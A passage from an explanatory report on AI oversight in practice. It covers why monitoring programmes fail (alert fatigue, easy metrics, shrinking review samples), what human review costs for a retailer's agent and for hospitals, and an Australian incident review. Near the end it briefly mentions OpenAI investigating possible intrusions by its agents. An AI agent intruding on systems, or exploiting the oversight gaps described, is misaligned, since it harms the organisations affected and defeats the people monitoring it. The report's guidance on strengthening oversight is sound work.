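In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its own review of the incident. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this does not yet create a duty to report. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so other agencies can't learn from its account of the delays.

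### How monitoring programmes fail

Many monitoring programmes that appear to work well no longer affect the system they monitor. One check is to ask which decisions changed in the last quarter because of the dashboard. If nobody can name one, or the same warning has been red for weeks, people are probably looking at the dashboard without acting on it. Often this is because nobody is responsible for acting on the charts. It helps to assign each threshold a named person and a deadline for responding, and to delete charts that could never change a decision.

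Alert fatigue sets in when most alerts are false. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC met the usual standard, but when it flagged a patient as high-risk, it was wrong most of the time. IHI warns that if a team gets ten alerts in a week and only one or two of the patients return, the team will soon ignore the alerts.

Signs of alert fatigue usually appear before anyone misses something important. Staff take longer to open alerts, close them within seconds or give the same reason for every dismissal. The retailer could plant a few sessions with known faults among the flagged ones and see how many its reviewers catch. If they miss many, the remedy is to send them fewer, better alerts, because telling tired people to pay more attention seldom works for long.

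The heart failure model also shows the appeal of easy metrics. The AUC was standard, and the data scientists could calculate it from records they already had. The oversight committee asked the useful question, which was how often a high-risk flag was correct. IHI recommends that hospitals also measure whether patients benefit and whether clinicians use the tool as intended, though measuring these takes much more work.

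A retailer might similarly report the share of sessions that end without a transfer to staff. This is easy to measure, but it counts customers who give up as successes. An improvement in the figure while complaints or repeat contacts increase is a warning sign. The retailer could instead measure how many customers return with the same problem within a week.

Samples often shrink because reviewers have other work. If the retailer's random sample drops from 300 sessions to 120, finding no serious failures in it means there could still have been up to 1,000 that week, instead of up to 400. A report that says only "no serious failures found" would hide this difference, so every result should include the number of sessions read.

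The missing sessions may also be the hardest ones, because busy reviewers tend to leave long sessions until last. The retailer can detect this by comparing the average length of the sessions it drew with that of the sessions it read. Reviewers who run out of time should drop sessions at random.

### Costs and staffing

Hospitals provide better evidence about staffing than about cost. IHI reports that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively, and that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. Measuring the effect on deaths or readmissions takes the most effort, because someone has to link the model's predictions to what later happened to each patient. IHI bases these conclusions on the experience of one group of organisations, not a survey, and doesn't estimate what the work costs.

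Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market for monitoring tools, but IHI says hospitals can't yet buy a ready-made system that continuously tracks performance, breaks the results down by patient group and detects drift as it occurs. A hospital that buys a tool will still need someone to interpret the results, whether an employee, a university partner or a consultant.

The cost of the retailer's reading is easier to estimate. At an assumed $40 an hour, 60 hours of reading a week costs about $125,000 a year, or six cents for each session the agent handles. Having a second reviewer read one session in ten adds about $12,000. If each reviewer reads for 20 hours a week to avoid fatigue, the retailer needs at least three reviewers, plus cover for holidays. The two weeks of extra reading after the model update add $4,800. These figures exclude the automated monitor and the engineers who repair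 what the reviewers find.

The same schedule would cost a hospital much more, $468,000 a year, if doctors had to do the reading at $150 an hour. IHI suggests structured review by clinicians as an early approach to monitoring AI that generates text, so hospitals may well face such costs.

An organisation with less money can read less if it accepts a weaker conclusion. If the retailer cut all three samples by two-thirds, reading would take 20 hours a week, but finding no serious failures in three months would be consistent with as many as about 92 serious failures a week, instead of 31. IHI recommends matching effort to risk, so a model that influences treatment for acutely ill patients gets far more attention than a tool that schedules appointments. The retailer could likewise cut the random sample first and keep all 100 high-stakes sessions.

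Investigating activity long afterwards can be far more expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day investigating its agents' past activity, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. The company was using AI to search 50 petabytes of data and had contacted more than 100 organisations about possible intrusions. One day of that spending would pay for the retailer's weekly reading for four years, although OpenAI is searching far more data than a retailer would hold.
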